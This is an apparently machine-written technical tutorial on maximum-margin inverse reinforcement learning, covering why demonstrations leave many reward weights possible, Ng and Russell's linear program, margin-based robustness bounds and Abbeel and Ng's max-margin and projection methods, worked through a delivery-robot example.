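# Maximum-margin selection among reward weights that fit demonstrations

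## Why demonstrations leave many reward weights possible

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from observed behavior and infers a reward function that would explain it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes the reward function, which gives each step a numerical score, and an algorithm searches for behavior that earns the highest total. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) describes two uses for the inverse method. One is giving a machine the preferences of the person it learns from, as in helicopter flight. The other is predicting what someone else will do, such as which routes taxi drivers will take.

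Researchers usually infer rewards from demonstrations because people can often do a task well without being able to write down what they are aiming for. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of highway driving. A driver trades off following distance, speed, pedestrians, lane choice and the number of lane changes, and a reward function needs an exact weight on each. Abbeel and Ng could drive competently but did not believe they could specify these weights. Showing someone how to drive is easier, but a demonstration almost never determines a single set of weights, so an algorithm that must return one needs a rule for choosing. Maximum-margin methods choose the weights that give the demonstrated behavior the largest reward advantage over its alternatives.

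### Rewards, policies and feature expectations

The standard model here is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of landing in each next state after a given action in a given state. It also has a distribution over starting states, a reward R(s) for each state s, and a discount factor γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1. A policy π is a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly at random. The value of a policy is the total reward it collects on average, with the reward at step t multiplied by γ^t so that later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. In the inverse problem, the learner has all of this except the reward, plus some behavior from a demonstrator, the person or policy it observes. (Most of the literature says "expert".)

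Margin methods usually assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. A feature is a measurement φ(s) of the state, such as the distance to the nearest pedestrian. With k features,

R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + … + w_kφ_k(s) = w·φ(s),

and the list of numbers w holds the reward weights. The assumption restricts less than it may seem to. The features can be any functions of the state, however complicated, and Abbeel and Ng point out that a separate feature for every state–action pair would allow any reward at all.

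Linearity also makes the value of a policy very simple. Writing E for the average over everything that chance might do,

value of π = E[Σ γ^t R(s_t)] = E[Σ γ^t w·φ(s_t)] = w·E[Σ γ^t φ(s_t)] = w·μ(π).

The weights come out of the average because they are the same at every step. What remains, μ(π), is the vector of k feature expectations, the expected discounted total of each feature under the policy. Two policies with the same feature expectations therefore have the same value under every w. The learner can estimate the demonstrator's feature expectations by adding up the discounted features along each recorded trajectory and averaging over trajectories.

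### What it takes for a demonstration to be optimal

Suppose an operator steers a delivery robot across a busy square. Two features describe each route, time saved and distance kept from pedestrians. The operator chooses route E, with feature expectations (4, 4), over two others. Route A is faster but passes closer to people, with (5, 2), and route B is slower but stays farther from them, with (0, 6).

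Route E is optimal under weights w if its value is at least as high as that of each alternative, so w·μ(E) ≥ w·μ(A) and w·μ(E) ≥ w·μ(B). Moving everything to one side turns each comparison into a condition on a difference vector d, the demonstrator's feature expectations minus those of the alternative:

- against A, d = (4, 4) − (5, 2) = (−1, 2), so −w₁ + 2w₂ ≥ 0;
- against B, d = (4, 4) − (0, 6) = (4, −2), so 4w₁ − 2w₂ ≥ 0.

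Both conditions limit how much a unit of distance can be worth relative to a unit of time. When the operator passed over A, they gave up one unit of time for two units of distance, so a unit of distance must be worth at least half a unit of time. When they passed over B, they gave up two units of distance for four of time, so a unit of distance can be worth at most two units of time. Any weights with w₂ between half of w₁ and twice w₁ satisfy both conditions. On a plot of w₁ against w₂, these weights fill a wedge between the directions (2, 1) and (1, 2).

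With more features and more alternatives the condition keeps its form: w·d ≥ 0 for every alternative. The number of alternatives is the awkward part. A process with 100 states and four actions has 4¹⁰⁰ policies that pick one fixed action per state. Fortunately a policy is optimal from every state exactly when no single change of action, followed by a return to the policy, would do better. Brown and Niekum (2018), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, credit Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell with the resulting list of inequalities. For each state s, each optimal action a and each other action b, it requires

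w·(μ(s,a) − μ(s,b)) ≥ 0,

where μ(s,a) is the vector of feature expectations from taking a in s and following the policy afterwards. In the 100-state process, with one optimal action per state, that makes 300 comparisons.

### The consistent set

The weight vectors that pass every comparison form the consistent set. Brown and Niekum call this set the behavioral equivalence class. In operations research, Chan, Mahmood and Zhu call it the inverse-feasible set in *Inverse Optimization* (2021).

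Each inequality w·d ≥ 0 restricts the weights to a half-space, one side of a flat boundary through the origin. The consistent set is the intersection of these half-spaces. Zattoni Scroccaro, Atasoy and Mohajerin Esfahani (2023), in *Learning in Inverse Optimization*, note that this makes it a cone, meaning that if w belongs to it, so does every positive multiple of w. The sum of two members also belongs to it, because the sum of two non-negative numbers is non-negative. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, identify it as a normal cone, a term from convex geometry. If routes A, E and B are plotted as points, E is a corner beyond the line from A to B, and the consistent weights are the directions in which E lies at least as far out as A and B.

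The cone always contains w = 0, because zero weights give every policy a value of zero and so make every policy optimal, including the demonstrated one. A solver that only has to satisfy the inequalities may well return this useless reward. Arora and Doshi credit Ng and Russell with first noticing that degenerate rewards like this one fit the data. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace the general observation that the problem has no unique answer to Russell in 1998.

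Sometimes only zero weights fit the demonstrations. Suppose the square had a fourth route, with feature expectations (5, 5). This route beats E on both features, its difference vector is (−1, −1), and the only weights in the wedge that satisfy −w₁ − w₂ ≥ 0 are w = 0. Either the operator made a mistake or cares about something that the two features leave out. *How Does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (2024) contains a general result of this kind for linear rewards: if no hyperplane separates the features of the demonstrator's actions from those of the other actions, the zero reward is the only consistent one.

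Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues give the simplest program that excludes zero, which is to find any w that satisfies the inequalities and has length 1. The length condition loses no generality, because multiplying all the weights by the same positive number never changes which policy is best. It keeps one weight vector for each direction in the cone. In the example, these vectors still form an arc of about 37 degrees, and every point on the arc is an equally good solution to the program.

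Excluding the zero reward can still leave other useless rewards. Kim and colleagues use a separate reward for each state–action pair and require the rewards to be non-negative and add up to one. A constant reward can meet both requirements, yet it makes all policies equally good.

Even knowing the demonstrator's whole policy exactly can leave many reward weights possible. Suppose the demonstrated policy strictly beats every other fixed-action policy under some w. There are finitely many such policies, so even the closest competitor does worse by some positive amount, and the demonstrated policy is still the best after a small enough change to w in any direction. All weights close enough to w therefore fit the policy too. Brown and Niekum give the example of a six-cell grid with white and grey cells, one weight for each color, and an exit in the top left corner. The full optimal policy shows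 that both weights are negative and that grey is bad enough to be worth a detour, which still leaves a wedge of possible weights. A single path can reveal less. One of their demonstrations leaves open the possibility that the two colors are equally bad, whereas a path from the top right corner would have revealed as much as the full policy. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, reach a similar conclusion for other kinds of feedback, including comparisons and corrections. They find that even unlimited feedback from one environment leaves some ambiguity, and they recommend observing the demonstrator in environments that work differently.

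The choice of weights matters when the learner must do more than repeat the demonstration. One reason to learn a reward is to use it somewhere new, and Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement*, stress that rewards which agree on the observed behavior may lead to different policies there. For example, the weights (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8) both have length 1 and make E the best of the three routes. Suppose the robot moves to another square, where it must choose between a fast route with feature expectations (6, 2) and a cautious one with (2, 6). The fast route scores higher under (0.8, 0.6), by 6.0 to 5.2, while the cautious route scores higher by the same amount under (0.6, 0.8), and the operator's behavior on the first square does not settle which route is right.

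### Gap and margin

A margin method chooses among the weight vectors that fit the demonstrations by measuring how far each inequality is from failing. The gap between the demonstrated behavior and one alternative is w·d, the difference in their values under w. The margin is the smallest gap over the alternatives considered, with the length of w held fixed. The table gives the gaps and the margin for several weight vectors of length 1.

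| Weights (time, distance) | Gap over A | Gap over B | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | −1.00 | 4.00 | −1.00 |
| (0.89, 0.45), the direction (2, 1) | 0.00 | 2.68 | 0.00 |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 |
| (0.71, 0.71) | 0.71 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| (0.45, 0.89), the direction (1, 2) | 1.34 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Weights outside the consistent set have a negative margin. For example, if only time mattered, the operator should have taken route A. The margin is zero on the edges of the wedge, where E ties with one of its rivals, and positive in between. The margin is larger at (0.6, 0.8) than at (0.8, 0.6), so a margin method would send the robot down the cautious route if these were the only two candidates.

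The limit on the size of w is essential because doubling w doubles every gap. For example, (0.6, 0.8) has a margin of 0.8 and (1.2, 1.6) has a margin of 1.6, though the two rank all routes identically. Without a limit, any weights with a positive margin could be scaled to give any other positive margin, so there would be no largest one. Abbeel and Ng require ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1, where ‖w‖₂ is the ordinary length √(w₁² + … + w_k²). When a positive margin is possible, the best w has length 1, since stretching a shorter vector would raise the margin. When it is not, as on the square with the extra (5, 5) route, no w has a larger margin than w = 0.

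We can also fix the margin and minimize the length instead. Dividing (0.6, 0.8) by its margin of 0.8 gives (0.75, 1), which has a margin of 1 and a length of 1.25. Any unit vector with positive margin m can be rescaled this way to have margin 1 and length 1/m, so maximizing the margin at fixed length gives the same direction as minimizing the length at fixed margin. This is why some presentations require a margin of 1 without explaining the number. *Learning from Failures* (2025) notes that the constant is arbitrary and rescales along with the weights.

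The margin also depends on the "alternatives considered" in its definition, which a person or an algorithm has to choose. The list must leave out E itself, whose gap is always zero, and near copies of E. For example, a policy that chooses at random at the start, following E with probability 0.99 and A otherwise, has one hundredth of A's gap. If the list included every such mixture, the gaps would come arbitrarily close to zero for any consistent w, and the margin could no longer distinguish between those weights.

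### Where the idea came from

Maximizing a margin is best known from the support vector machine, which separates two classes of points with the flat boundary that leaves the widest clear space on either side. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell proposed something similar for inverse reinforcement learning. They used linear programming to find the reward that best separates the observed policy from inferior ones. Abbeel and Ng made the connection to support vector machines explicit in 2004. If the demonstrator's feature expectations are labeled +1 and those of the alternatives −1, the weights they want are perpendicular to the widest-margin boundary between the two. *Maximum Margin Planning* (Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich, 2006) drew on later work by Ben Taskar and colleagues, who had extended margins from single labels to structured outputs such as sequences.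 Ratliff and colleagues treated a whole policy as the output and required a wider margin over alternatives that differ more from the demonstration.

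## Ng and Russell's linear program: adding up the gaps

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell present three algorithms that score a reward by adding up its gaps, whereas the margin defined above is the smallest gap. The simplest algorithm gives every state its own reward and assumes that the learner knows the demonstrator's whole policy. Another defines the reward as a weighted sum of features, and the third works from recorded trajectories. Adding up the gaps can select different weights than maximizing the smallest gap does, including weights that fail when the learner's model of the world is slightly wrong.

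### The optimality condition in matrix form

Ng and Russell consider a process with n states and a list R of n rewards, one per state. This is the earlier setup with one feature for each state, so R serves as the reward weights. For each action a, row i of the matrix P_a gives the probability of each next state after taking action a in state i. To keep the notation short, Ng and Russell relabel the actions in each state so that the demonstrator always takes a₁, which may mean "left" in one state and "up" in another.

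Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, derive the condition in a few lines. Under the demonstrator's policy, the value of a state is its reward plus the discounted average value of the next state. Writing V for the list of all n values,

V = R + γP_a₁V, so V = (I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R,

where I is the identity matrix. The inverse exists because γ is below 1. It equals I + γP_a₁ + γ²P_a₁² + …, so its entry in row i and column j is the expected discounted number of visits to state j by someone who starts in state i.

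Now suppose the demonstrator tried another action a once and then returned to the policy. The reward in the current state is the same either way, so only the next states matter. The demonstrated action is at least as good if P_a₁V ≥ P_aV in every row. Substituting for V gives

(P_a₁ − P_a)(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a other than a₁.

The vector F_ai is row i of the matrix that multiplies R. It lists how many more discounted visits each state gets when the demonstrator takes a₁ instead of a in state i. Apart from a factor of γ, F_ai is the difference vector d for that pair of actions and F_ai·R is the gap.

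A two-state example illustrates the formula. A robot is either in a corridor or at its charging dock. From both states, the demonstrated action leads to the dock and the other action leads to the corridor. With γ = 0.9, a robot that starts in the corridor and follows the demonstrator makes 1 visit to the corridor and 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9 discounted visits to the dock. Starting at the dock, it makes 10 discounted visits there. F is therefore (0, 10) − (1, 9) = (−1, 1) in both states, so the condition requires the dock's reward to be at least as large as the corridor's.

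Equal rewards for the corridor and the dock also pass this test, since the gaps are all zero. Zhu and colleagues give constant rewards like these as an example of the trivial solutions that the inequalities alone do not rule out.

### What the program maximizes

Ng and Russell therefore add an objective. In the form that both Zhu and colleagues and Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate, the full program is:

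maximize Σᵢ min over a ≠ a₁ of (F_ai·R) − λ‖R‖₁

subject to F_ai·R ≥ 0 for every state i and every a ≠ a₁, and |Rᵢ| ≤ R_max for every i.

The minimum selects the gap to the next-best action in each state, and the sum adds these gaps across states. *Learning From Observing Behavior* (Parr, 2024), a set of lecture slides from Brown University, gives a variant that sums over all the other actions as well as over states. There, a large gap to a terrible action can offset a small gap to a good one in the same state, which the minimum prevents. Both versions allow a large gap in one state to offset a small gap in another.

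The term ‖R‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the rewards, and the designer sets λ. The penalty favors rewards that are zero in most states, which Ng and Russell regard as simpler. The bound R_max fixes the scale of the rewards, as the limit on the length of w did earlier. Zhu and colleagues say it can be any positive number.

The minimum is not a linear function of R, but a standard step makes the program linear. The learner adds a variable tᵢ for each state, requires tᵢ to be no larger than any of that state's gaps, and maximizes the sum of the tᵢ. At the optimum, each tᵢ equals the smallest gap in its state. A similar step handles absolute values. A linear program has no local optima for a solver to get stuck in, and Zhu and colleagues see this as the main reason to return to a method from 2000. In psychology and neuroscience, the fields they have in mind, researchers infer what an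 animal is pursuing and base further analyses on the result, so a method that gives a different reward on every run would be a serious problem.

### How a sum can hide a tie

Return to the delivery robot, and suppose that the operator faced the two alternatives at separate junctions, A at one and B at the other. The gaps are −w₁ + 2w₂ and 4w₁ − 2w₂, as before. Each junction has a single alternative, so the program simply adds the two:

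(−w₁ + 2w₂) + (4w₁ − 2w₂) = 3w₁.

The sum of the gaps does not depend on w₂, the weight on distance from pedestrians, because raising w₂ widens the gap over A by exactly as much as it narrows the gap over B.

With each weight bounded by 1 and the penalty applied to the weights, the program maximizes 3w₁ − λ(|w₁| + |w₂|) over the consistent set. For any positive λ, lowering w₂ improves the objective until w₂ reaches half of w₁, on the edge of the wedge. Along that edge, the objective increases with w₁ as long as λ is below 2, so the answer for every λ between 0 and 2 is (1, 0.5).

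| Weights (time, distance) | Gap over A | Gap over B | Sum of gaps | Smallest gap | Score with λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5) | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| (1, 0.75) | 0.5 | 2.5 | 3 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| (0.8, 1) | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| (0.5, 1) | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |

The operator demonstrated E rather than A, yet the chosen weights give both routes the same reward. A robot that maximized this reward could take either one. The objective was supposed to separate the demonstrated behavior from its alternatives, but here it puts E far ahead of B and level with A. If the program maximized the smallest gap under the same bounds, it would choose the weights (0.8, 1), which put E ahead of both A and B by 1.2.

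Removing the penalty does not reliably fix this. With λ = 0, the first three rows of the table all score 3, and so does everything between them. A solver may return any of these, including the tie. (The absence of local optima guarantees a unique best score, but it does not guarantee a unique best reward.)

Adding up the gaps does have a practical advantage when two actions do the same thing in some state. This happens in many processes. For example, a robot in a corner may be able to push against either of two walls. If the demonstrator takes one of those actions, the gap to the other is zero under every reward. A criterion based on the smallest gap then works only if someone removes the duplicate from the list, as with the copies of E earlier. The duplicate adds zero to the sum, so it doesn't affect which reward is selected.

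### How large the penalty can be

Along the edge of the wedge, w₂ is half of w₁, and the score is 3w₁ − 1.5λw₁, which is positive when λ is below 2. When λ is above 2, every nonzero choice of weights has a negative score, so the program returns zero weights, the useless reward that the objective was meant to exclude.

Zhu and colleagues give a general formula for a value of λ above which the zero reward is optimal. When each state has only one alternative, as here, the formula gives the largest absolute slope of the summed gap with respect to any one weight. The summed gap is 3w₁, with slopes 3 and 0, so the formula gives 3, although the zero reward is already optimal above 2. The two values differ because the formula's derivation leaves out the optimality constraints. Without them, the weights (1, 0) would score 3 − λ and beat the zero reward until λ = 3, but these weights make A better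 than E, so the constraints rule them out. The formula therefore gives an upper bound on the threshold.

This causes little trouble in practice. Zhu and colleagues suggest finding the threshold by bisection instead of computing the formula. Each step solves the program at some λ, then lowers λ if the answer is zero and raises it if not. Because each trial includes the constraints, the search finds the right value. They then use a λ just below the threshold, arguing that this gives the simplest nonzero reward. The choice makes no difference for the delivery robot, since every λ below the threshold leads to the same tie with A.

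### Features, trajectories and inconsistent behavior

A car's position and speed can take infinitely many values, so a learner cannot give each state its own reward or write an inequality for each. For such problems, Ng and Russell define the reward as a weighted sum of features, which keeps every gap linear in the weights. The learner then checks the gaps at a sample of states.

With a limited set of features, there may be no nonzero weights that make the demonstrated policy optimal. Parr describes the remedy as replacing hard constraints with a soft penalty. Positive gaps are added to the objective unchanged, while negative gaps are doubled first, so a gap of −1 subtracts 2. Each weight must stay between −1 and 1. The solution can now include a violation in one state if it gains more than twice as much elsewhere, so the demonstrated policy need not be optimal under the resulting reward.

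The version for trajectories drops the assumption that the learner knows the policy. *Learning from humans*, a 2018 explainer in the online AI magazine The Gradient, describes the procedure. The learner starts with a random policy as the only alternative. It estimates the demonstrator's value and each alternative's value from the starting state by averaging over many sampled runs, then solves a linear program for the weights that maximize the demonstrator's total lead over the alternatives. It finds the best policy for those weights by ordinary reinforcement learning, adds that policy to the alternatives, and solves the program again. The program now compares whole policies. Reinforcement learning takes the most computation, since the learner must solve the forward problem completely in every round. Parr calls the proposal "not very practical/efficient but still important first step".

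Zhu and colleagues address a different kind of misfit, in which the demonstrator pursues one goal after another, so no single reward explains the whole record and the original program is likely to return zero. Their version splits the record into segments and, within each segment, imposes the constraints only on the states the demonstrator visited. They tested it on a 48 × 48 grid where a "greedy snake" chases a reward that jumps to a new cell whenever the snake reaches it. The record had 2,022 actions and 48 reward locations. In every segment, the inferred reward was highest at the correct cell, and the inferred rewards predicted 94% of the snake's actions. Solving all 48 programs took 432 milliseconds. The test is easier than it sounds, because Zhu and colleagues gave the program the times at which the reward moved, and the snake ends each segment at the reward.

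### What the experiments recovered

Ng and Russell tried their algorithms on three small problems. Shaz-5, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Experiments*, a public code repository, describes the setups and reimplements them:

- In a 5 × 5 grid, an agent starts in the lower-left square and heads for the upper-right one, where the episode ends. Each move has a 30% chance of going in a random direction instead.
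- In the "mountain car" task, a car has to reach the top of a hill. The true reward is −1 per step until it gets there. The learner may use only the car's position, through 26 bell-shaped features.
- In a continuous version of the grid, the states fill a unit square and each move covers 0.2 plus some noise. The true reward is 1 in the far corner region, 0.2 wide and 0.2 high, and 0 elsewhere. The learner uses two-dimensional bell-shaped features and sampled trajectories.

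Based on looking at plots, Shaz-5 reports a close match to the true reward on the small grid, the right overall structure for mountain car, and "reasonable solutions" on the continuous grid.

Zhu and colleagues tested the program on a larger grid, with 16 × 16 cells, five actions and a 10% chance of a random move. They gave it the full optimal policy and set λ to 2 and R_max to 100. The solver took 1.65 seconds. The recovered reward had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the true one, where 1 means the same direction and a random reward scores about 0. The best policy under the recovered reward chose the same action as the true policy in 94% of cells.

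The last figure is below 100%, which is a little surprising because the constraints require the true policy to be optimal in every cell under the recovered reward. If a planner still chose a different action in about 15 of the 256 cells, the two actions must have tied there, barring rounding errors. This looks like the delivery robot's problem on a larger scale, with a high total gap but no gap in some of the states included in the sum.

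### Requiring a gap everywhere

Komanduru and Honorio replace the sum with a requirement on each comparison. Their program, which the conference version of Komanduru and Honorio states in full, is:

minimize ‖R‖₁ subject to F_ai·R ≥ 1 for every state i and every a ≠ a₁.

By the scaling argument from the previous section, this chooses the same direction as maximizing the smallest gap with ‖R‖₁ held at 1. It is a margin method in the strict sense, with the reward's size measured by the sum of its absolute values. It also resembles a support vector machine, with the vectors F_ai as one class and the origin in place of the other.

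Whether the program has a solution depends on where the origin lies relative to the points F_ai. Take the smallest convex shape that contains all of them (their convex hull). Komanduru and Honorio distinguish three regimes, and the delivery robot can illustrate each of them, with difference vectors in place of F_ai:

- **The origin is inside the hull.** No nonzero reward makes the demonstrated policy optimal. This happened on the square with the extra (5, 5) route, which beat E on both features.
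- **The origin is on the boundary.** Some nonzero rewards fit, but under each of them the demonstrated policy ties with an alternative. Suppose the operator could also have taken a route with feature expectations (3, 6). Route E lies exactly halfway between this route and A, so E can never beat both, and only weights in the direction (2, 1) make it optimal.
- **The origin is outside.** Infinitely many directions fit, and under some of them the demonstrated policy strictly beats every alternative. The original three routes are a case of this.

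The case with the origin inside needs a qualification. When every state has its own reward, nonzero constant rewards always satisfy the inequalities, so the classification makes sense only after excluding these trivial solutions.

The program requires the origin to be outside. Komanduru and Honorio express this as β-strict separability, which holds if some reward R* with ‖R*‖₁ = 1 makes every gap at least β, where β > 0. The largest such β is the margin. For the delivery robot, the margin is 2/3, reached at the weights (4/9, 5/9), where both gaps are equal. The program rescales these weights until both gaps are 1 and returns (2/3, 5/6).

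### Why errors up to half of β are harmless

A learner seldom knows the transition probabilities exactly. It estimates them by trying actions and counting where they lead, then solves the program with estimated vectors instead of the true F_ai. The resulting reward makes the demonstrated policy optimal under the estimated probabilities, and Komanduru and Honorio ask when it also makes the policy optimal under the true ones.

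Suppose no entry of any estimated vector is off by more than ε. A gap is the sum of the entries, each multiplied by its reward, so the estimated gap and the true gap under R differ by at most ε‖R‖₁. The proof uses this bound in both directions.

1. Under R*, every true gap is at least β, so every estimated gap is at least β − ε. Dividing R* by β − ε raises the estimated gaps to at least 1. The rescaled reward therefore satisfies the learner's constraints, and its size is 1/(β − ε).
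2. The learner's answer R̂ is the smallest reward that satisfies those constraints, so its size is at most 1/(β − ε).
3. Every estimated gap under R̂ is at least 1. Every true gap is therefore at least 1 − ε/(β − ε), and this is zero or more whenever ε ≤ β/2.

Smaller errors keep every true gap above zero. If ε is at most β/3, for instance, every true gap is at least 1/2. For the delivery robot, β/2 is 1/3, so the learner can misjudge each entry of both difference vectors by up to 1/3, in any combination, and E is still optimal under the weights it finds.

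Ng and Russell's program offers no such protection in this example. Suppose the learner estimates the difference vector against A as (−0.9, 2) when the true vector is (−1, 2), and estimates the one against B exactly. With λ = 1, the linear program returns (1, 0.45), which lies on the edge of the estimated wedge and so has no margin to absorb even a small error. E's true gap over A is then −1 + 0.9 = −0.1, and a robot with these weights would take the route that the operator rejected. From the same estimates, Komanduru and Honorio's program returns about (0.65, 0.79), which gives E a true gap over A of about 0.94.

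The learner can use this argument without β, because the true gaps are at least 1 − ε‖R̂‖₁ and it can compute ‖R̂‖₁ from its own answer. In the example, ‖R̂‖₁ is about 1.44, so with errors of at most 0.1 the true gaps must be at least 0.85. Komanduru and Honorio recommend this check because in practice people may not know whether a given problem is separable.

### How many samples the guarantee needs

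Each entry of F_ai adds up discounted visits over the whole future, so a small error in the transition probabilities can grow. If every estimated probability is within ε of the truth, Komanduru and Honorio show that the entries of F_ai are within 2ε((n − 1)γ + 1)/(1 − γ)². Setting this to at most β/2 gives the accuracy that the learner needs, and the number of samples rises with the inverse square of that accuracy. The result is that

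m ≥ (64/(αβ²)) · (((n − 1)γ + 1)/(1 − γ)²)² · log(4nk/δ)

samples are enough for the demonstrated policy to be optimal under R̂ with probability at least 1 − δ. Here k is the number of actions, and α is a lower bound on the chance of reaching each state from the starting state in one step. For fixed α, γ and δ the bound is of order (n²/β²) log(nk). The conference version replaces n² with the square of the largest number of next states that any action can lead to, which is a big saving in a grid, where each move reaches only a few neighboring cells.

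Komanduru and Honorio ran experiments with five states, five actions, γ = 0.1 and β of about 0.0032. If α takes its highest possible value, 1/5, and δ is 0.05, the bound requires about 710 million samples, mostly because β is so small. At γ = 0.1, a reward two steps away counts for only 1% as much as an immediate one, and raising γ to 0.9 would multiply the bound by about 70,000.

Komanduru and Honorio compared the two programs on 30 random processes with five states and five actions, and 30 with seven of each. An appendix adds 20 runs with ten of each. They estimated the transition probabilities from trajectories with random actions, gave both programs the same estimates, and counted a trial as a success if the demonstrated policy was optimal under the recovered reward with the true probabilities. Their program succeeded in nearly 100% of trials once the number of samples passed the order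 of magnitude in the theorem. They write that the linear program "falls far behind". The conference version also reports that their program outperformed three later methods, one of them Bayesian.

This is good evidence for the specific weakness that the delivery robot illustrates, but the measure of success is strict. With five states and five actions, a reward has to pass 20 comparisons, and a single gap slightly below zero fails it. A program that often produces ties will fail this test with the smallest error, even when the resulting policy collects almost as much reward as the demonstrator's. The success rates do not distinguish these near misses from rewards that are badly wrong.

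The theorem guarantees that the demonstrated policy remains optimal under R̂. This is also true of every other member of the consistent set, so the theorem doesn't show that R̂ is the reward the demonstrator was pursuing. If the operator's real weights were proportional to (0.8, 0.6), the program would still return (2/3, 5/6), even with perfect knowledge of the square.

A program that requires a gap of 1 everywhere can rule out the true reward. In Ng and Russell's 5 × 5 grid, only the goal square carries a reward. From a square on the diagonal between start and goal, going up and going right are equally good by symmetry, so the true gap is zero. Rescaling the reward leaves that gap at zero, so the program must return some other reward or none. Ng and Russell's constraints allow zero gaps, so the true reward remains a candidate. Which program is preferable depends partly on whether the demonstrator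 preferred the chosen actions or picked arbitrarily between equally good ones.

### The same guarantee for continuous states

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in a Continuous State Space with Formal Guarantees* (2021), Dexter, Bello and Honorio extend this result to states that can be any number between −1 and 1. They write the transition probabilities as a sum of standard functions, such as sines and cosines, and estimate the coefficients by drawing states at random, taking an action in each and recording the next state. The reward is a weighted sum of the same functions. Under their assumptions, if any reward makes the demonstrated policy optimal, one of this form does too.

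There are two new sources of error, because the learner has to cut off the infinite sum after K functions and can check the gaps at only finitely many states. To handle the unchecked states, Dexter and colleagues assume that a gap under a reward of size 1 changes by at most ρ per unit of distance. If every state is within a distance c of a checked one, such a gap can drop by at most cρ between checks. The program still picks the smallest weights for which every checked gap is at least 1. The tolerated error becomes (β − cρ)/2, which approaches β/2 as the checks get denser. The number of samples is of order K²/(β − cρ)² · log(K/δ), much like the earlier bound with K in place of n.

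An experiment tested the formula on random problems with three actions, a discount factor of 0.7 and β of about 0.04. In 240 trials, the failure rate fell with the number of samples as the formula predicts, for several values of K. However, the theorem limits the size of the transition coefficients to about 0.71 at this discount factor, and the test problem had a value of 1.45. The experiment therefore does not directly check the guarantee, but it suggests that the scaling holds more widely than the proof does.

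States with many dimensions remain difficult because the number of states to check grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Dexter and colleagues doubt that any general method can avoid this, but they propose a method for cases where the dimensions fall into groups that evolve independently of one another. The learner can then solve a small problem for each group and add up the rewards.

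In both the finite and the continuous case, the theorems cover only errors about the environment. They assume that the demonstrator's action in every state is known and optimal. With only a few recorded trajectories, neither assumption is guaranteed to hold.

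## Abbeel and Ng's max-margin and projection methods

Abbeel and Ng start from recorded trajectories and look for a policy that earns nearly as much as the demonstrator under the demonstrator's unknown reward, without trying to recover that reward. For this they need only an estimate of the demonstrator's feature expectations, μ_E.

Matching the feature expectations is enough because, for any policy π and any weights w of length at most 1,

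|w·μ(π) − w·μ_E| ≤ ‖w‖₂ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖₂ ≤ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖₂.

If the feature expectations of the two policies are within ε of each other, so are their values under every such w. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) concludes that the learner therefore doesn't have to recover the true weights. The idea also extends beyond weighted sums of a few features. *Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) points out that a learner who matches the demonstrator's average on every function in a class performs as well as the demonstrator under any reward in that class.

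### The max-margin loop

The max-margin method builds up a list of policies:

1. Pick any policy, compute its feature expectations and put it on the list.
2. Find the weights w, of length at most 1, that maximize the smallest gap between the demonstrator and the policies on the list. This smallest gap is the margin t.
3. If t is at most ε, stop and return the list.
4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to compute the optimal policy for the reward w·φ(s), add it to the list and go back to step 2.

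Step 2 maximizes t subject to ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1 and w·μ_E ≥ w·μ_j + t for every policy j on the list. The limit on the Euclidean length of w makes this a quadratic program. Ng and Russell's method for trajectories has a similar loop, but it adds up the gaps and needs only a linear program.

This is the support vector machine problem mentioned earlier, with μ_E on one side of the boundary and the listed policies on the other. The margin t is the full width of the empty space between them. The policies whose gap is exactly t (the tight comparisons) are support vectors, so removing any other policy from the list would leave w unchanged. Every policy's gap must be at least the same t, however bad the policy is. Maximum margin planning later changed this requirement.

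When the loop stops, no w of length 1 or less gives the demonstrator a value more than ε above that of every policy on the list. So under the true reward, at least one of the policies is within ε of the demonstrator. Which one depends on the true weights, which are unknown. Abbeel and Ng suggest that the designer examine the policies and pick one. Alternatively, the learner can mix them by choosing one at random at the start of each run and following it to the end. A mixture's feature expectations are the weighted average of its members', so the learner picks the mixture whose feature expectations are closest to μ_E. With k features, this mixture needs at most k + 1 of the policies.

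A mixture matches the demonstrator only on average. For example, a delivery robot that takes route A on 68% of its runs and route B on 32% has feature expectations of about (3.41, 3.27), fairly close to the operator's (4, 4), yet it never takes the operator's route. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016) lists this as a limitation of methods based on linear rewards. Its method replaces the fixed features with a trained neural network, so in principle the learner can reproduce the demonstrator's behavior exactly.

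### The projection method on the delivery robot

The projection method replaces the quadratic program with a formula. Instead of using the whole list in step 2, it keeps one running point m, which is always the feature expectations of some mixture of the policies found so far. When a new policy arrives with feature expectations p, the method draws the line from m to p and moves m to the point on that line closest to μ_E:

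new m = m + λ(p − m), with λ = (p − m)·(μ_E − m) / ‖p − m‖².

The next weights are w = μ_E − m, and the margin t is the length of w. These weights don't have length 1, but that doesn't change which policy is optimal.

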